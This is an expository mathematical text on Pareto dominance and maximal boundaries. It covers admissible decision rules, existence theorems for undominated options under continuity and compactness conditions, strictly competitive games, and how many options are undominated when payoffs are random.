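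A complete class is minimal if no smaller part of it is complete. If a minimal complete class exists, it is exactly the set of admissible rules, a result for which Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, refers to Wald's 1950 book. Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, since nothing is strictly preferred to an admissible rule. If a minimal complete class also contained an inadmissible rule x, it would have to contain something strictly preferred to x, and therefore strictly preferred to everything that x is strictly preferred to. The class would then still be complete without x, so it would not be minimal. Conversely, *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 2.1*, a set of course solutions from UCLA, shows that if the admissible rules form a complete class, that class is minimal. If any one of them were removed, no remaining rule would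 be strictly preferred to it.

A minimal complete class need not exist. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*, study e-variables, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis. An e-variable gives each observation a nonnegative value, and its average is at most 1 whenever the hypothesis is true. Higher values give more powerful tests, so one e-variable is at least as good as another if it is at least as high at every observation. A minimal complete class of e-variables exists exactly when, for every e-variable, some admissible one is at least as good. This is Carfì's cofinality condition applied to e-variables.

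Larsson and colleagues construct a hypothesis for which the condition fails. Observations are numbers from 0 to 1. The hypothesis contains the uniform distribution and every distribution that puts half its probability on 0 and half on some point x. An e-variable h must then average at most 1 over the interval and satisfy h(0) + h(x) ≤ 2 for every x.

If h(0) is below 1, h cannot equal 2 − h(0) at every positive x, because its average over the interval would then exceed 1, so some positive point y has room for a higher value. Raising h at y alone does not change the average, which means h is not admissible. If h(0) equals 1, no other value can exceed 1. The only admissible e-variable is therefore the constant 1, which does not cover the e-variable that equals 2 at one positive point and 0 elsewhere. The constant 1 provides no evidence, so a statistician who kept only admissible e-variables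 would lose every useful test.

Complete classes are valuable when they exist. Clerico gives the example of testing whether a number q is the median of a distribution. An e-variable can work like a bet, with one stake on the next observation falling below q and another on it falling above. If both stakes are positive, subtracting the smaller from each leaves the payout the same when the observation differs from q and raises it when the observation equals q, so only one-sided bets can be admissible. For every other e-variable for this hypothesis, some one-sided bet pays at least as much whatever the observation. Clerico extends such results to sequences of observations and shows that, for a broad family of hypotheses, any test can be replaced by one built from maximal bets that rejects the hypothesis no later, whatever the data.

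An inadmissible rule can look perfectly sensible. Suppose we want to estimate d unknown numbers from one measurement of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The obvious estimate is the list of measurements X. (With several measurements of each number, their sample mean plays the same part.) Its risk is d, whatever the true values are. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that when d is at least 3, another rule has lower risk everywhere. It multiplies every measurement by

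1 − (d − 2)/|X|²,

where |X|² is the sum of the squared measurements. The risk of this rule is

d − (d − 2)² E[1/(d − 2 + 2K)],

where E stands for an average and K is a Poisson random variable whose mean is half the sum of the squares of the true values. If all the true values are zero, K is always zero and the risk is d − (d − 2) = 2. With ten unknown numbers, the James–Stein risk is therefore 2 when they are all zero, against 10 for the raw measurements. If each of the ten is 1, it is about 6.2. It rises towards 10 as the true values move away from zero, but never reaches it. With one or two unknown numbers, the obvious estimate is admissible.

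The James–Stein rule is not admissible either. When |X|² is less than d − 2, its multiplier is negative, which reverses the sign of every measurement. Estimating zero in those cases lowers the risk further. So we can prove that a rule lies off the boundary, and even find a better one, without finding an admissible rule.

An admissible rule does not necessarily improve on an inadmissible one. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates zero is admissible, because its risk is zero when the true values are all zero and no other rule can match that. But its risk grows without limit as the true values move away from zero, while the risk of the raw measurements stays at d. Cofinality guarantees that some undominated option is at least as good as the one we discard, but not that every undominated option is. In the running example, a chooser who swaps option d (2, 2) for option a (6, 1) gives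 up some of the second payoff.

A Bayes rule minimises average risk for some prior, which assigns probabilities to the states. Wald's main theorem shows that, under general conditions, the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the geometry. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in each state, and allowing randomised rules makes the set of points convex. Admissible rules lie on the set's lower edge, and a flat surface that touches the set at one of them gives a prior for which that rule is best.

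In *Statistical decision functions*, a review of Wald's book, Robbins (1951) agreed that a statistician loses nothing by considering only an essentially complete class, but added that even a minimal one is usually too large to settle which rule to use. Robbins discussed the book's example of estimating the probability of success from N trials. The rule with the lowest worst-case risk has a risk of 1/(2 + 2√N)² for every true probability. With 100 trials, that is about 0.0021, while the observed proportion of successes has a risk of 0.0025 if the true probability is ½ and 0.0009 if it is 0.1. Neither rule is better for every true probability, and Robbins found it hard to believe that the first was superior.

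The boundary can exclude many options or none, depending on the information available. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker who must decide from data whether to introduce a treatment. If enough data would reveal the treatment's effect exactly, a classic result of Karlin and Rubin (1956) shows that the policy maker need only consider threshold rules, which introduce the treatment when the estimated effect exceeds some fixed number. Every other rule has a threshold rule that beats it. In the 2023 paper's setting, even unlimited data would only narrow the effect down to a range, and every rule is admissible. The boundary is then the whole set, so it is trivially cofinal and excludes nothing.

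## When undominated options exist

In a finite set of n options, repeatedly moving to a strictly preferred option must end at an undominated one after at most n − 1 moves. The boundary is therefore cofinal, meaning that every option is either undominated or dominated by an undominated one. Cofinality depends on transitivity, but an undominated option exists as long as strict preference has no cycles. The argument also works in an infinite set if no sequence of such moves can go on forever. For example, someone who prefers larger numbers and can pick any whole number up to 10, including negative ones, will reach 10 after finitely many moves.

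Some infinite sets have no undominated member. In the set 1, 2, 3, …, each number is followed by a larger one. A disc without its edge is bounded, but it has no undominated points under the Pareto order either, because each point has a better one slightly up and to the right. The points that would have been undominated lie on the missing edge.

### Zorn's lemma

A chain is a set of options in which any two can be compared. An upper bound of a chain is an option at least as good as everything in it. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain in a non-empty preordered set has an upper bound in the set, then the set has a maximal element. Textbooks usually state the lemma for partial orders, but it extends to preorders by grouping indifferent options.

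Both examples above violate the lemma's condition. The numbers 1, 2, 3, … form a chain with no upper bound. In the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the points (t, t) with t between 0 and 1/√2 form a chain. An upper bound would need both coordinates to be at least 1/√2, so it would lie on or outside the missing edge.

One proof of the lemma extends the climb from the finite case. After infinitely many moves, we jump to an upper bound of everything visited so far and continue. The climb must stop because it eventually runs out of options. Each move selects one option from possibly many better ones, with no rule for which to select. We need the axiom of choice to make infinitely many such selections. It states that every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set. Given the other standard axioms of set theory, Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of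 choice. A proof that relies on the axiom shows that an undominated option exists without showing how to find one.

If every chain in S has an upper bound, the lemma also gives cofinality, meaning that for every option x in S, some undominated option is at least as good as x. Let U(x) be the set of options in S at least as good as x. By transitivity, an upper bound of any non-empty chain in U(x) is also in U(x), so U(x) has a maximal element m. Any option in S strictly preferred to m would also be in U(x), so m is undominated in S.

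A boundary can be cofinal even if some chain has no upper bound. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, … in their usual order and, for each n, add an option mₙ that is better than 1, …, n and incomparable with everything else. Every option then has an undominated option at least as good as it, but no option is at least as good as all the numbers.

### Compact sets with closed upper sets

Checking every chain is rarely practical, but compactness can make this unnecessary. A set is compact if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it. Equivalently, if every finite subfamily of a family of its closed subsets has a common point, then so does the whole family. In finite-dimensional Euclidean space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.

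If S is compact and U(x) is closed for every x, Ward's theorem guarantees an undominated option. The proof below shows that the boundary also covers all of S.

1. Take any non-empty chain C. The sets U(c), for c in C, are all closed.
2. Any finitely many members of C include a best one, which belongs to U(c) for each of them. Any finitely many of the sets U(c) therefore have a point in common.
3. By compactness, all the sets U(c) have a point in common. That point is at least as good as everything in C, so it is an upper bound.
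4. By Zorn's lemma, every option in S has an undominated option at least as good as it.

The theorem applies directly to continuous payoffs. Under the Pareto order, U(x) consists of the strategies y with uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i. Each inequality defines a closed set, so their intersection U(x) is closed for any number of payoffs. The payoffs need only be upper semicontinuous, meaning that for every number r the strategies scoring at least r form a closed set. Such a payoff may jump up at a single point but not down. Carfì's two triangles, whose boundaries do not cover them, are not compact because one lacks half of an edge and the other has an endless strip attached.

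*Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri 2021) traces the theorem to a lemma in a 1945 article on fixed points by the topologist A. D. Wallace. Wallace's student L. E. Ward restated it as a theorem in 1954. *Relations on topological spaces* (Wallace 1962) gives a shorter proof that starts from a chain C that cannot be extended. By Step 3, some point m is at least as good as everything in C. If some z were strictly preferred to m, z would be comparable with everything in C and so would already belong to it. But then m would be at least as good as z, a contradiction.

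### Compact sets with open lower sets

Economists often use a different condition. Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved that a compact set has an undominated option if strict preference has no cycles and, for every option x, the set of options strictly worse than x is open. Mark Walker published a version in 1977, and the result is now known as the Bergstrom–Walker theorem.

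The proof needs neither Zorn's lemma nor transitivity. Suppose every option is dominated. Then every option is strictly worse than some other, so the sets L(x) cover S. By compactness, finitely many of them, L(x₁), …, L(xₙ), cover S. At least one of x₁, …, xₙ has none of the others strictly preferred to it. But that option also belongs to some L(xⱼ), so xⱼ is strictly preferred to it, which is a contradiction.

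Ward's theorem, by contrast, requires transitivity. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations*, consider a circle of radius 1 on which each point is worse than the point one unit further clockwise, with no other preferences. The circumference, 2π, is irrational, so no number of one-unit steps leads back to the start. The circle is compact, and the upper sets are closed because each point has only one point better than it, yet no point is undominated. If we add the preferences that transitivity requires, the points at least as good as x become x and every point a whole number of units clockwise from it. These come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle but do not include them all, so the upper sets are no longer closed.

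The Bergstrom–Walker theorem guarantees an undominated option but not a cofinal boundary. In one example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, with those below 1 ranked in the usual way and 1 incomparable with all of them. For each x below 1, the options strictly worse than x form the set [0, x), which is open in the interval. No option is strictly worse than 1, and the empty set is also open, so the theorem applies. The boundary is {1}, because every number below 1 is worse than some larger number below 1. But 1 covers only itself, so a chooser who kept only the boundary would lose every other option and have nothing at least as good as any of them. Ward's theorem does not apply, because for x below 1, U(x) is [x, 1), which is not closed.

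The Pareto order usually has closed upper sets but not open lower sets. In the unit square, (½, ½) is strictly worse than (1, ½), but raising the first option's second payoff even slightly makes the two incomparable. The preorder behind weak Pareto efficiency ranks one option above another only if it is better on every payoff. With finitely many continuous payoffs, its lower sets are open, but its upper sets are generally not closed.

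David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that an incomplete preorder can rarely have both kinds of continuity in full. In *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, Gorno and Rivello (2020) explain that if "at least as good as" is closed and strict preference is open on a connected set, an incomplete preorder contains no strict preferences, so every option is undominated. Closed upper sets and open lower sets are weaker requirements and can occur together. They do, for example, when 0 and 1 are incomparable, both are strictly preferred to every number between them, and all the numbers between them are indifferent. Both theorems then apply.

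### Maximising a score instead

If f is an upper semicontinuous, strictly increasing function on a compact set, maximising f gives an undominated option. The maximum exists because the sets {y : f(y) ≥ f(x)}, one for each option x, are closed, and any finitely many of them share a point, the defining x with the highest value of f. By compactness, all the sets share a point. That point maximises f, and it is undominated because f is strictly increasing. This argument does not use Zorn's lemma.

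Maximising f can also establish cofinality, meaning that for every option x some undominated option is at least as good. If U(x), the set of options at least as good as x, is closed, we can maximise f over U(x) instead of S. The maximiser is undominated because any option strictly preferred to it would also lie in U(x) and have a higher value of f. With finitely many continuous payoffs, their sum is a suitable f, so an ordinary problem with several objectives does not require the axiom of choice. For an infinite sequence of continuous payoffs, all between 0 and 1, we can add them with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

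This method assumes that a suitable function exists. The function must score strictly preferred options higher, but it can give indifferent options different scores, because the argument for an undominated maximum never uses equal scores for them. *Maximal elements of quasi upper semicontinuous preorders on compact spaces* (Bosi and Zuanon, 2017) shows that on a compact set with a notion of distance, an upper semicontinuous function of this kind exists exactly when the preorder is quasi upper semicontinuous. A preorder is quasi upper semicontinuous when some preorder with closed upper sets keeps all of the original's strict preferences.

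Quasi upper semicontinuity also gives a short proof that every compact set has an undominated option. By Ward's theorem, the second preorder has one. That option is also undominated under the original preorder, because the second preorder keeps every strict preference. In the example where 1 is incomparable with all smaller numbers, the usual ranking of the whole interval can serve as the second preorder, and 1 is the greatest option under it. So 1 is undominated under the original preorder too, but it does not cover the other numbers because the original preorder does not rank it above them.

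### Weaker continuity conditions

Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026), in *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities*, survey the conditions under which a preorder on a compact set has an undominated option. They also credit Tian and Zhou with introducing "transfer" conditions in 1995.

| Condition | What it requires | Existence proof |
|---|---|---|
| Upper semiclosed | U(x) is closed for every x | Ward |
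| Upper semicontinuous | L(x) is open for every x | Bergstrom |
| Weakly upper semicontinuous | If y ≻ x, some open set contains x but not y, and contains everything its members are at least as good as | Bosi and Zuanon (2013) |
| Weakly upper continuous | If y ≻ x, then y is at least as good as everything close enough to x | Tian and Zhou |
| Transfer weakly upper continuous | If y ≻ x, some option y′ is at least as good as everything close enough to x | Tian and Zhou |
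| Quasi upper semicontinuous | A preorder with closed upper sets keeps every strict preference | Bosi and Zuanon |

Upper semiclosed and upper semicontinuous preorders are both weakly upper semicontinuous, and every weakly upper semicontinuous preorder is quasi upper semicontinuous. Nosratabadi's partial upper continuity implies the transfer condition on compact sets. Of the conditions in the table, only upper semiclosedness guarantees a cofinal boundary. For example, the preorder that makes 1 incomparable with the smaller numbers meets all the other conditions, but its boundary covers almost none of the options.

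Quasi upper semicontinuity does not imply the transfer condition. In a simplified version of an example from Bosi and Zuanon, suppose the rational numbers from 0 to 1 are ranked as usual and every irrational number is incomparable with everything else. The usual ranking of all the numbers from 0 to 1 keeps every strict preference and has closed upper sets, so the preorder is quasi upper semicontinuous. But 1 is strictly preferred to 0, and any neighbourhood of 0 contains irrational numbers, so no option is at least as good as every option in the neighbourhood.

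The transfer condition does not imply quasi upper semicontinuity either. The lexicographic order on the unit square, which compares first coordinates and uses the second only to break ties, meets the transfer condition because (1, 1) is at least as good as everything. Bosi and Zuanon mistakenly present it as an example of a quasi upper semicontinuous preorder. The points (½ + 1/n, 0) are all strictly preferred to (½, 1), and they converge to (½, 0). A preorder with closed upper sets that kept these preferences would have to rank (½, 0) at least as high as (½, 1). But the lexicographic order ranks (½, 1) strictly above (½, 0), so no preorder with closed upper sets can keep all its strict preferences.

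The transfer condition holds whenever a greatest option exists, so it can hold for a set and fail for some of its subsets. Quartieri adapts an example from Tian and Zhou in which a number x from 0 to 1 scores x + 1 if it is rational and x if it is not. The greatest option is 1. If we allow only numbers up to e/3 (about 0.906), which is irrational, there is no greatest option, because there is always a rational number closer to e/3 that scores higher. A shopper's options change with prices and income, so economists want a guarantee that every compact set of options that might arise has an undominated one. Ward's condition and the Bergstrom–Walker condition both provide this guarantee.

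For a single set, continuity conditions have little content unless we fix in advance which options count as close together. Alcantud (2002), in *Characterization of the existence of maximal elements of acyclic relations*, proved that the Bergstrom–Walker conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when we may choose the topology (the rule for which sets are open). To see why they are necessary, if m is undominated, we can call a set open when it omits m or is the whole of S. S is then the only open set containing m, so every open cover includes S, and S is compact. Each L(x) is open because m is not strictly worse than anything, so L(x) omits m.

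A guarantee that covers every compact subset restricts the topology more. *On the Existence of Greatest Elements and Maximizers* (Quartieri, 2022) shows that a complete preorder has a greatest option in every non-empty compact subset exactly when its upper sets are closed in some topology that keeps every originally compact set compact. The lexicographic order meets this condition, although its upper sets are not closed in the usual topology. The paper leaves open whether a similar topological test exists for incomplete preorders.

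### Limits of undominated options

Even a compact set with continuous payoffs can have a boundary that is not closed. In the earlier example of two joined segments, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 0), the undominated points of the first segment come arbitrarily close to (1, 0), but (1, 0) is dominated by (2, 0). A search that moves along the boundary towards (1, 0) therefore converges to a dominated option. However close the search gets, switching to (2, 0) would still raise the first payoff by at least one unit.

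With three payoffs, undominated points can converge to a dominated one even in a convex set. An example is the smallest convex set containing the point (1, 0, 1) and the disc of radius 1 around the origin in the plane where the third payoff is 0. The points (cos θ, sin θ, 0) are undominated for every angle θ strictly between 0° and 90°. As θ falls to zero, they approach (1, 0, 0), which is dominated by (1, 0, 1).

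If the lower sets L(x) are open, the boundary is closed, because the set of dominated options is the union of these sets and a union of open sets is open. With finitely many continuous payoffs, the set of weakly efficient options is therefore closed, so a limit of efficient options is at least weakly efficient. In the two-segment example, (1, 0) is weakly efficient because (2, 0) is not better on the second payoff.

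A related problem arises when the set of options changes. For a complete, continuous ranking, Claude Berge's maximum theorem implies that if the sets of options converge to a compact set, any limit of best options is a best option in the limiting set. Gorno and Rivello show that when the ranking is incomplete, a limit of undominated options can be dominated. In their example, Ann has 1 unit of money to spend on quantities q₁ and q₂ of two goods. She ranks one bundle at least as high as another when it does at least as well on both q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. The first good costs 1 and the second costs 1 + 1/n. For every n, the bundle (1, 0) is undominated, because no other affordable bundle reaches a total quantity of 1. In the limit the second good also costs 1, so Ann can afford (0, 1). This bundle has the same total quantity as (1, 0) but scores 2 instead of 1 on q₁ + 2q₂, so (1, 0) is now dominated.

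Gorno and Rivello prove that a limit of undominated options is undominated if the ranking is fixed and midpoint continuous and the sets of options are compact and convex. Midpoint continuity means that whenever y ≻ x, the segment from y to x contains a point z, other than x, such that everything close enough to z is strictly preferred to everything close enough to x. If the limit x were worse than some available y, then z would also be available, because the limiting set is convex. The sets converging to the limiting set would eventually contain options close to z. Those options would be strictly preferred to the undominated options approaching x, which is impossible.

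The Pareto order on the plane is not midpoint continuous. The point (1, 1) is strictly preferred to (1, 0), but every point between them also has a first payoff of 1, so a tiny increase in the first payoff of (1, 0) removes the preference. A ranking is midpoint continuous if it comes from finitely many continuous payoffs that are strictly quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two different options always scores higher than the worse of the two. If y ≻ x, the option halfway between them beats x on every payoff, and small changes to that option or x cannot reverse this. Ann's two scores are not strictly quasiconcave because they are linear. For example, every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same total quantity.

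Gorno and Rivello apply this result to the efficient ways of dividing goods among several people, but their application has a gap. A person who cares only about their own share is indifferent between two divisions that differ only in what others receive, and between either one and any mixture of them. Their payoff is therefore not strictly quasiconcave over whole divisions, even if it is over their own share. The conclusion still holds if preferences are continuous and everyone always wants more of every good. A limit of efficient divisions is at least weakly efficient, meaning that no other division makes everyone better off. If another division made one person better off and nobody worse off, that person could give a little to everyone else and leave everyone better off, which weak efficiency rules out.

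A second theorem allows the ranking to change and does not require convex sets. Gorno and Rivello assume that the rankings, viewed as closed sets of pairs, converge along with the compact sets of options. A maximal chain is a chain to which no further option can be added. If every limit of maximal chains is itself a maximal chain in the limiting problem, then limits of undominated options are also undominated. The proof uses Gorno's earlier result that an option is undominated exactly when it is the best member of some maximal chain.

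Ann's problem violates this condition. While the second good costs more than 1, the bundles (t, 0), with t from 0 to 1, form a maximal chain. No affordable bundle containing some of the second good can be added to it. Such a bundle either is incomparable with (1, 0) or has two scores of at most 1, the first lower than the second, which makes it incomparable with (t, 0) for any t between them. Once the price falls to 1, Ann can afford (0, 1), which can be added to the top of the chain. The chain is then no longer maximal, and (1, 0) is no longer the best member of a maximal chain.

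The condition on chains is not always necessary, but Gorno and Rivello show that it becomes necessary under three further assumptions: the limiting ranking is a partial order, each approximating set has an option strictly between any two that are strictly ranked, and the indifference classes in those sets are connected. The condition then holds exactly when every limit of undominated options is undominated and every limit of minimal options (those not strictly preferred to any other) is minimal.

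## When every option is undominated

In some sets, every option is undominated. The boundary is then the whole set, so it rules out no options, as with the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari.

### The exact condition

The maximal boundary of a set S is all of S if and only if no option in S is strictly preferred to another. If y ≻ x for some x and y in S, then x is not maximal, so it is not in the boundary. Conversely, if some x in S is not in the boundary, then some y in S is strictly preferred to x. The result holds for finite and infinite sets and needs no continuity conditions.

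Without strict preferences, x ≿ y always implies y ≿ x, so the preorder is an equivalence relation and options in different indifference classes are incomparable. Each division of S into classes corresponds to one such preorder. Six options can be divided into classes in 203 ways, so 203 of the 209,527 preorders on six options leave every option undominated.

The condition takes a simpler form for some kinds of preorder.

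- **Partial order:** Different options are never indifferent, so every two options must be incomparable.
- **One payoff:** Every two strategies are comparable, so all of them must tie. The payoff is constant.
- **Two payoffs:** Each payoff must be a strictly decreasing function of the other.

With two payoffs, if no strategy is strictly preferred to another, strategies with the same first payoff must also have the same second payoff, and a strategy with a higher first payoff must have a lower second payoff. Each payoff is therefore a strictly decreasing function of the other. Conversely, if the payoffs are related in this way, no strategy can improve on one payoff without losing on the other, so none is strictly preferred to another. In the set {a, b, b′, c}, for example, first payoffs of 1, 3 and 6 go with second payoffs of 6, 3 and 1.

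With three payoffs, the first no longer determines the others. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) have the same first payoff but are incomparable.

More generally, every option in S is undominated exactly when some strictly increasing function is constant on S. If such a function is constant on S, there can be no strict preferences in S, because the function would have to give the preferred option a higher value. Conversely, if there are no strict preferences, any constant function is strictly increasing, since it only has to give indifferent options the same value.

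### Taking the boundary twice

No maximal option is strictly preferred to another, so by the condition above, the boundary of the boundary is the boundary itself. This is true even if the boundary is empty or does not cover the rest of the set.

A second round can remove more options only if the preorder changes. For example, a new payoff might separate b from b′. In games, deleting one player's strategies can change how the other player's strategies compare. Carfi (2011), in *Reactivity in decision-form games*, calls a game "reduced" when each player's boundary is that player's whole strategy set.

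### Constant-sum and strictly competitive games

An outcome of a game consists of one strategy for each player, and the Pareto order ranks outcomes by the players' payoffs. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total at every outcome. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum.

Every outcome of a constant-sum game is Pareto efficient, however many players there are. A Pareto improvement would give somebody more and nobody less, which is impossible when the total is fixed. When three people divide €12, giving it all to one person is as efficient as giving each of them €4. This applies only to outcomes, so a player can still have a strictly dominated strategy, one that gives a lower payoff than another whatever the opponents do.

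Even if the payoff totals differ, every outcome is efficient when some weighted sum of the payoffs is constant and all the weights are positive. Suppose a game has two outcomes, with payoffs (2, 0) and (0, 1). The first payoff plus twice the second is 2 at both outcomes, so both are efficient. A constant sum doesn't guarantee this if a weight is zero. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the lists (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same weighted sum, although the second is strictly preferred. Negative weights fail too. If two players always receive equal payoffs, the difference between their payoffs is constant, but both players prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1).

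A two-player game is strictly competitive, or adversarial, if the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so that player 1 does at least as well at outcome *a* as at outcome *b* exactly when player 2 does at least as well at *b* as at *a* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser 2024, *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*). This is the same condition as the one for two payoffs, so a two-player game is strictly competitive exactly when all its outcomes are efficient.

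Such a game need not have a constant weighted sum. Suppose its outcomes have payoffs (6, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 6). Moving from the first to the second, player 1 loses three units and player 2 gains two. Moving from the second to the third, player 1 loses two and player 2 gains three. No fixed pair of positive weights keeps the weighted sum constant across both moves.

If the players can randomise, the game may stop being strictly competitive. Suppose player 1 chooses among those three outcomes and player 2 has only one strategy. If player 1 chooses the first and third outcomes with equal probability, each player gets an average of 3½, which both prefer to (3, 3).

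Khan and colleagues prove that a game that remains strictly competitive when players randomise must have a constant weighted sum. More precisely, if the strategy sets are convex and each payoff is linear in each player's strategy, the game is strictly competitive exactly when

u₂ = −αu₁ + β, with α > 0.

The weighted sum αu₁ + u₂ then equals β, so rescaling one player's payoffs produces a zero-sum game. In the proof, −u₁ and u₂ both represent player 2's ranking of the outcomes. A 1978 theorem of Fishburn and Roberts implies that two such representations can differ only in scale and starting point. Luce and Raiffa relied on the zero-sum result in 1957 and Aumann stated it in 1987, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou complained in 2009 that nobody had published a proof, and they supplied one for games with finitely many actions.

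A similar result holds for any number of players if they can randomise jointly: all outcomes are efficient exactly when some weighted sum of the payoffs, with positive weights, is constant. Joint randomisation makes the set of available payoff lists convex, and from a point in its relative interior it is possible to move a little way in every direction the set allows. If every point is efficient, none of these directions raises one payoff without lowering another. Stiemke's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then gives positive weights for which the weighted sum is the same throughout the set.

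Any two-player game becomes strictly competitive if we keep only its efficient outcomes, because the boundary contains no strict preferences. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes a bargaining model with this structure. The players first commit to threats they will carry out if negotiations fail, and then make demands. If the demand stage always ends efficiently, the threats only determine which efficient outcome the players reach. One player can then gain from a change in threats only at the other's expense, even though the payoffs do not sum to a constant and the full game contains outcomes that are bad for both.

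### Preferences that make every allocation efficient

*A Partial Order on Preference Profiles* (Gao, 2023) fixes the possible allocations and compares preference profiles, which specify everyone's preferences over them. In a game with fixed payoffs, by contrast, the players' preferences are given. In the simplest example, two people each receive one of two pens. If one prefers the red pen and the other prefers the blue, only one allocation is efficient, and both people get their favourite. If both prefer the red pen, both allocations are efficient, but each leaves one person with the blue pen. Gao ranks the first profile above the second.

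The general definition uses each person's ranking of the allocations. An allocation's rank is one more than the number of allocations that person strictly prefers to it, so a favourite has rank 1. Profile P is at least as favourable as profile P′ if we can match every efficient allocation under P′ to an efficient allocation under P that gives each person a rank at least as good. The matching must use every efficient allocation under P at least once.

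The profiles in which everyone has the same unique favourite are at the top of this order. When there are at least two people, the profiles at the bottom are those in which every allocation is efficient and nobody is indifferent between any two allocations. The second condition excludes universal indifference, which also makes every allocation efficient but involves no real conflict, because everyone ranks every allocation first.

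Adding up the ranks gives half of the proof. Suppose there are M allocations, P meets both conditions, and P is at least as favourable as P′.

1. All M allocations are efficient under P, and the matching must use each of them. P′ must therefore have M efficient allocations too, matched one to one with those of P.
2. Under P, each person's ranks are 1, 2, …, M. Ties can only lower the total of a person's ranks, so the total under P′ cannot be higher.
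3. No rank under P is worse than the rank matched to it under P′. Since the total under P′ is no higher, all the matched ranks must be equal.

P′ is therefore exactly as favourable as P, and no profile is strictly less favourable. Gao proves the other half by turning a profile with an inefficient allocation into a less favourable profile. The basic step swaps that allocation with a better one in one person's ranking. In the pen example, this swap makes both people want the same pen.

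If people care only about what they receive, ranking the items in the same order puts them in conflict over who gets what. Suppose three people each get one of three pens, and all rank the pens in the same order. All six allocations are efficient, because any exchange that gives someone a better pen gives someone else a worse one. If the pens are scored 3, 2 and 1, every allocation totals 6, so this is a constant-sum problem. If there is a fourth pen that everyone likes least, 18 of the 24 possible allocations use it, and these are inefficient because whoever gets it could swap it for the unused pen.

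Whether a profile is better because it is easier to satisfy is a separate question. Gao compares a person's ranks under one set of preferences with the same person's ranks under another, and concedes that the meaning of such comparisons is open to question. Gao never compares one person's satisfaction with another's.

### Random options with many payoffs

Payoffs rarely conflict as exactly as they do in a constant-sum game, but when there are many payoffs, almost every option can be undominated by chance.

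Suppose n options each have d payoffs, all drawn independently from continuous distributions, so that ties have probability zero. Let E_d(n) be the expected number of undominated options. With one payoff, only the option with the highest payoff is undominated, so E₁(n) = 1.

For more payoffs, sort the options by their last payoff, highest first. No option can be strictly preferred to one that comes earlier in this order. The u-th option is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first u options on the other d − 1 payoffs. The order of the last payoffs reveals nothing about the others, so each of the first u options has the same chance of being undominated on them, which is E_{d−1}(u)/u. Adding these chances gives

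E_d(n) = E_{d−1}(1)/1 + E_{d−1}(2)/2 + … + E_{d−1}(n)/n.

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for the probability that a particular option is undominated. With two payoffs, these probabilities sum to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n over all n options, or about 7.5 for 1,000 options.

| Number of payoffs | Expected number undominated out of 1,000 |
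|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | over 999 |

For a fixed number of payoffs d, the expected number of undominated options among n is close to (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)! when n is large enough, where log is the natural logarithm. The approximation can be poor for ordinary values of n. For 1,000 options, it gives 24 with three payoffs, when the expected number is 28.8, and 99 with ten payoffs, when the expected number is 765.

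The chance that two options are comparable is 2^(1−d), because the option with the higher first payoff must also be higher on each of the other d − 1 payoffs, each with probability ½. A set of 1,000 options contains 499,500 pairs. With 30 payoffs, the expected number of comparable pairs is 499,500/2²⁹, or about 0.0009, so the chance that any pair is comparable is below 0.1%, and the boundary is almost certainly the whole set.

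Jacobovic and Zuk show that the chance of a particular option being undominated tends to 1 if the number of payoffs grows faster than log n, and to 0 if it grows more slowly. For 1,000 options, log n is about 7. It takes more payoffs to make it likely that all n options are undominated at once. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, put that threshold at (2/log 2) log n, or about 2.885 log n, which is about 20 payoffs for 1,000 options and 40 for a million.

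Near the threshold, the number of dominated options approximately follows a Poisson distribution. For 1,000 options with 20 payoffs, this gives a 39% chance that none is dominated. Ilienko and Jin also studied options with exactly r others strictly preferred to them. The expected number of these options starts to vanish at the same point for every fixed r of 2 or more. This point comes slightly before the threshold, at about 18 payoffs for 1,000 options.

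Coarse payoffs can greatly enlarge or shrink the boundary. Suppose each payoff is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with each answer equally likely. With three questions, about 125 of 1,000 options have three yeses, and these tied options form the boundary. With ten questions, a formula from Jacobovic and Zuk gives an expected boundary of only about 7 options, compared with 765 for continuous payoffs, because many options have all the yeses of some other option and at least one more, and so dominate it.

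### Correlated payoffs

Positive correlation between payoffs makes options easier to compare. With perfect correlation, all the payoffs give the same ranking and the problem reduces to one payoff.

Even moderate positive correlation can undo the effect of having many payoffs. Suppose there are d normally distributed payoffs, and every two have a correlation of ½. The differences between two options' payoffs then have the same correlations as V₁ − V₀, …, V_d − V₀, where V₀, …, V_d are independent draws from one normal distribution. All the differences are positive exactly when V₀ is the smallest of the d + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(d + 1). They are equally likely to be all negative, so the two options are comparable with probability 2/(d + 1). With 30 payoffs this is about 6.5%, so 1,000 options contain about 32,000 comparable pairs on average, compared with 0.0009 if the payoffs are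 independent.

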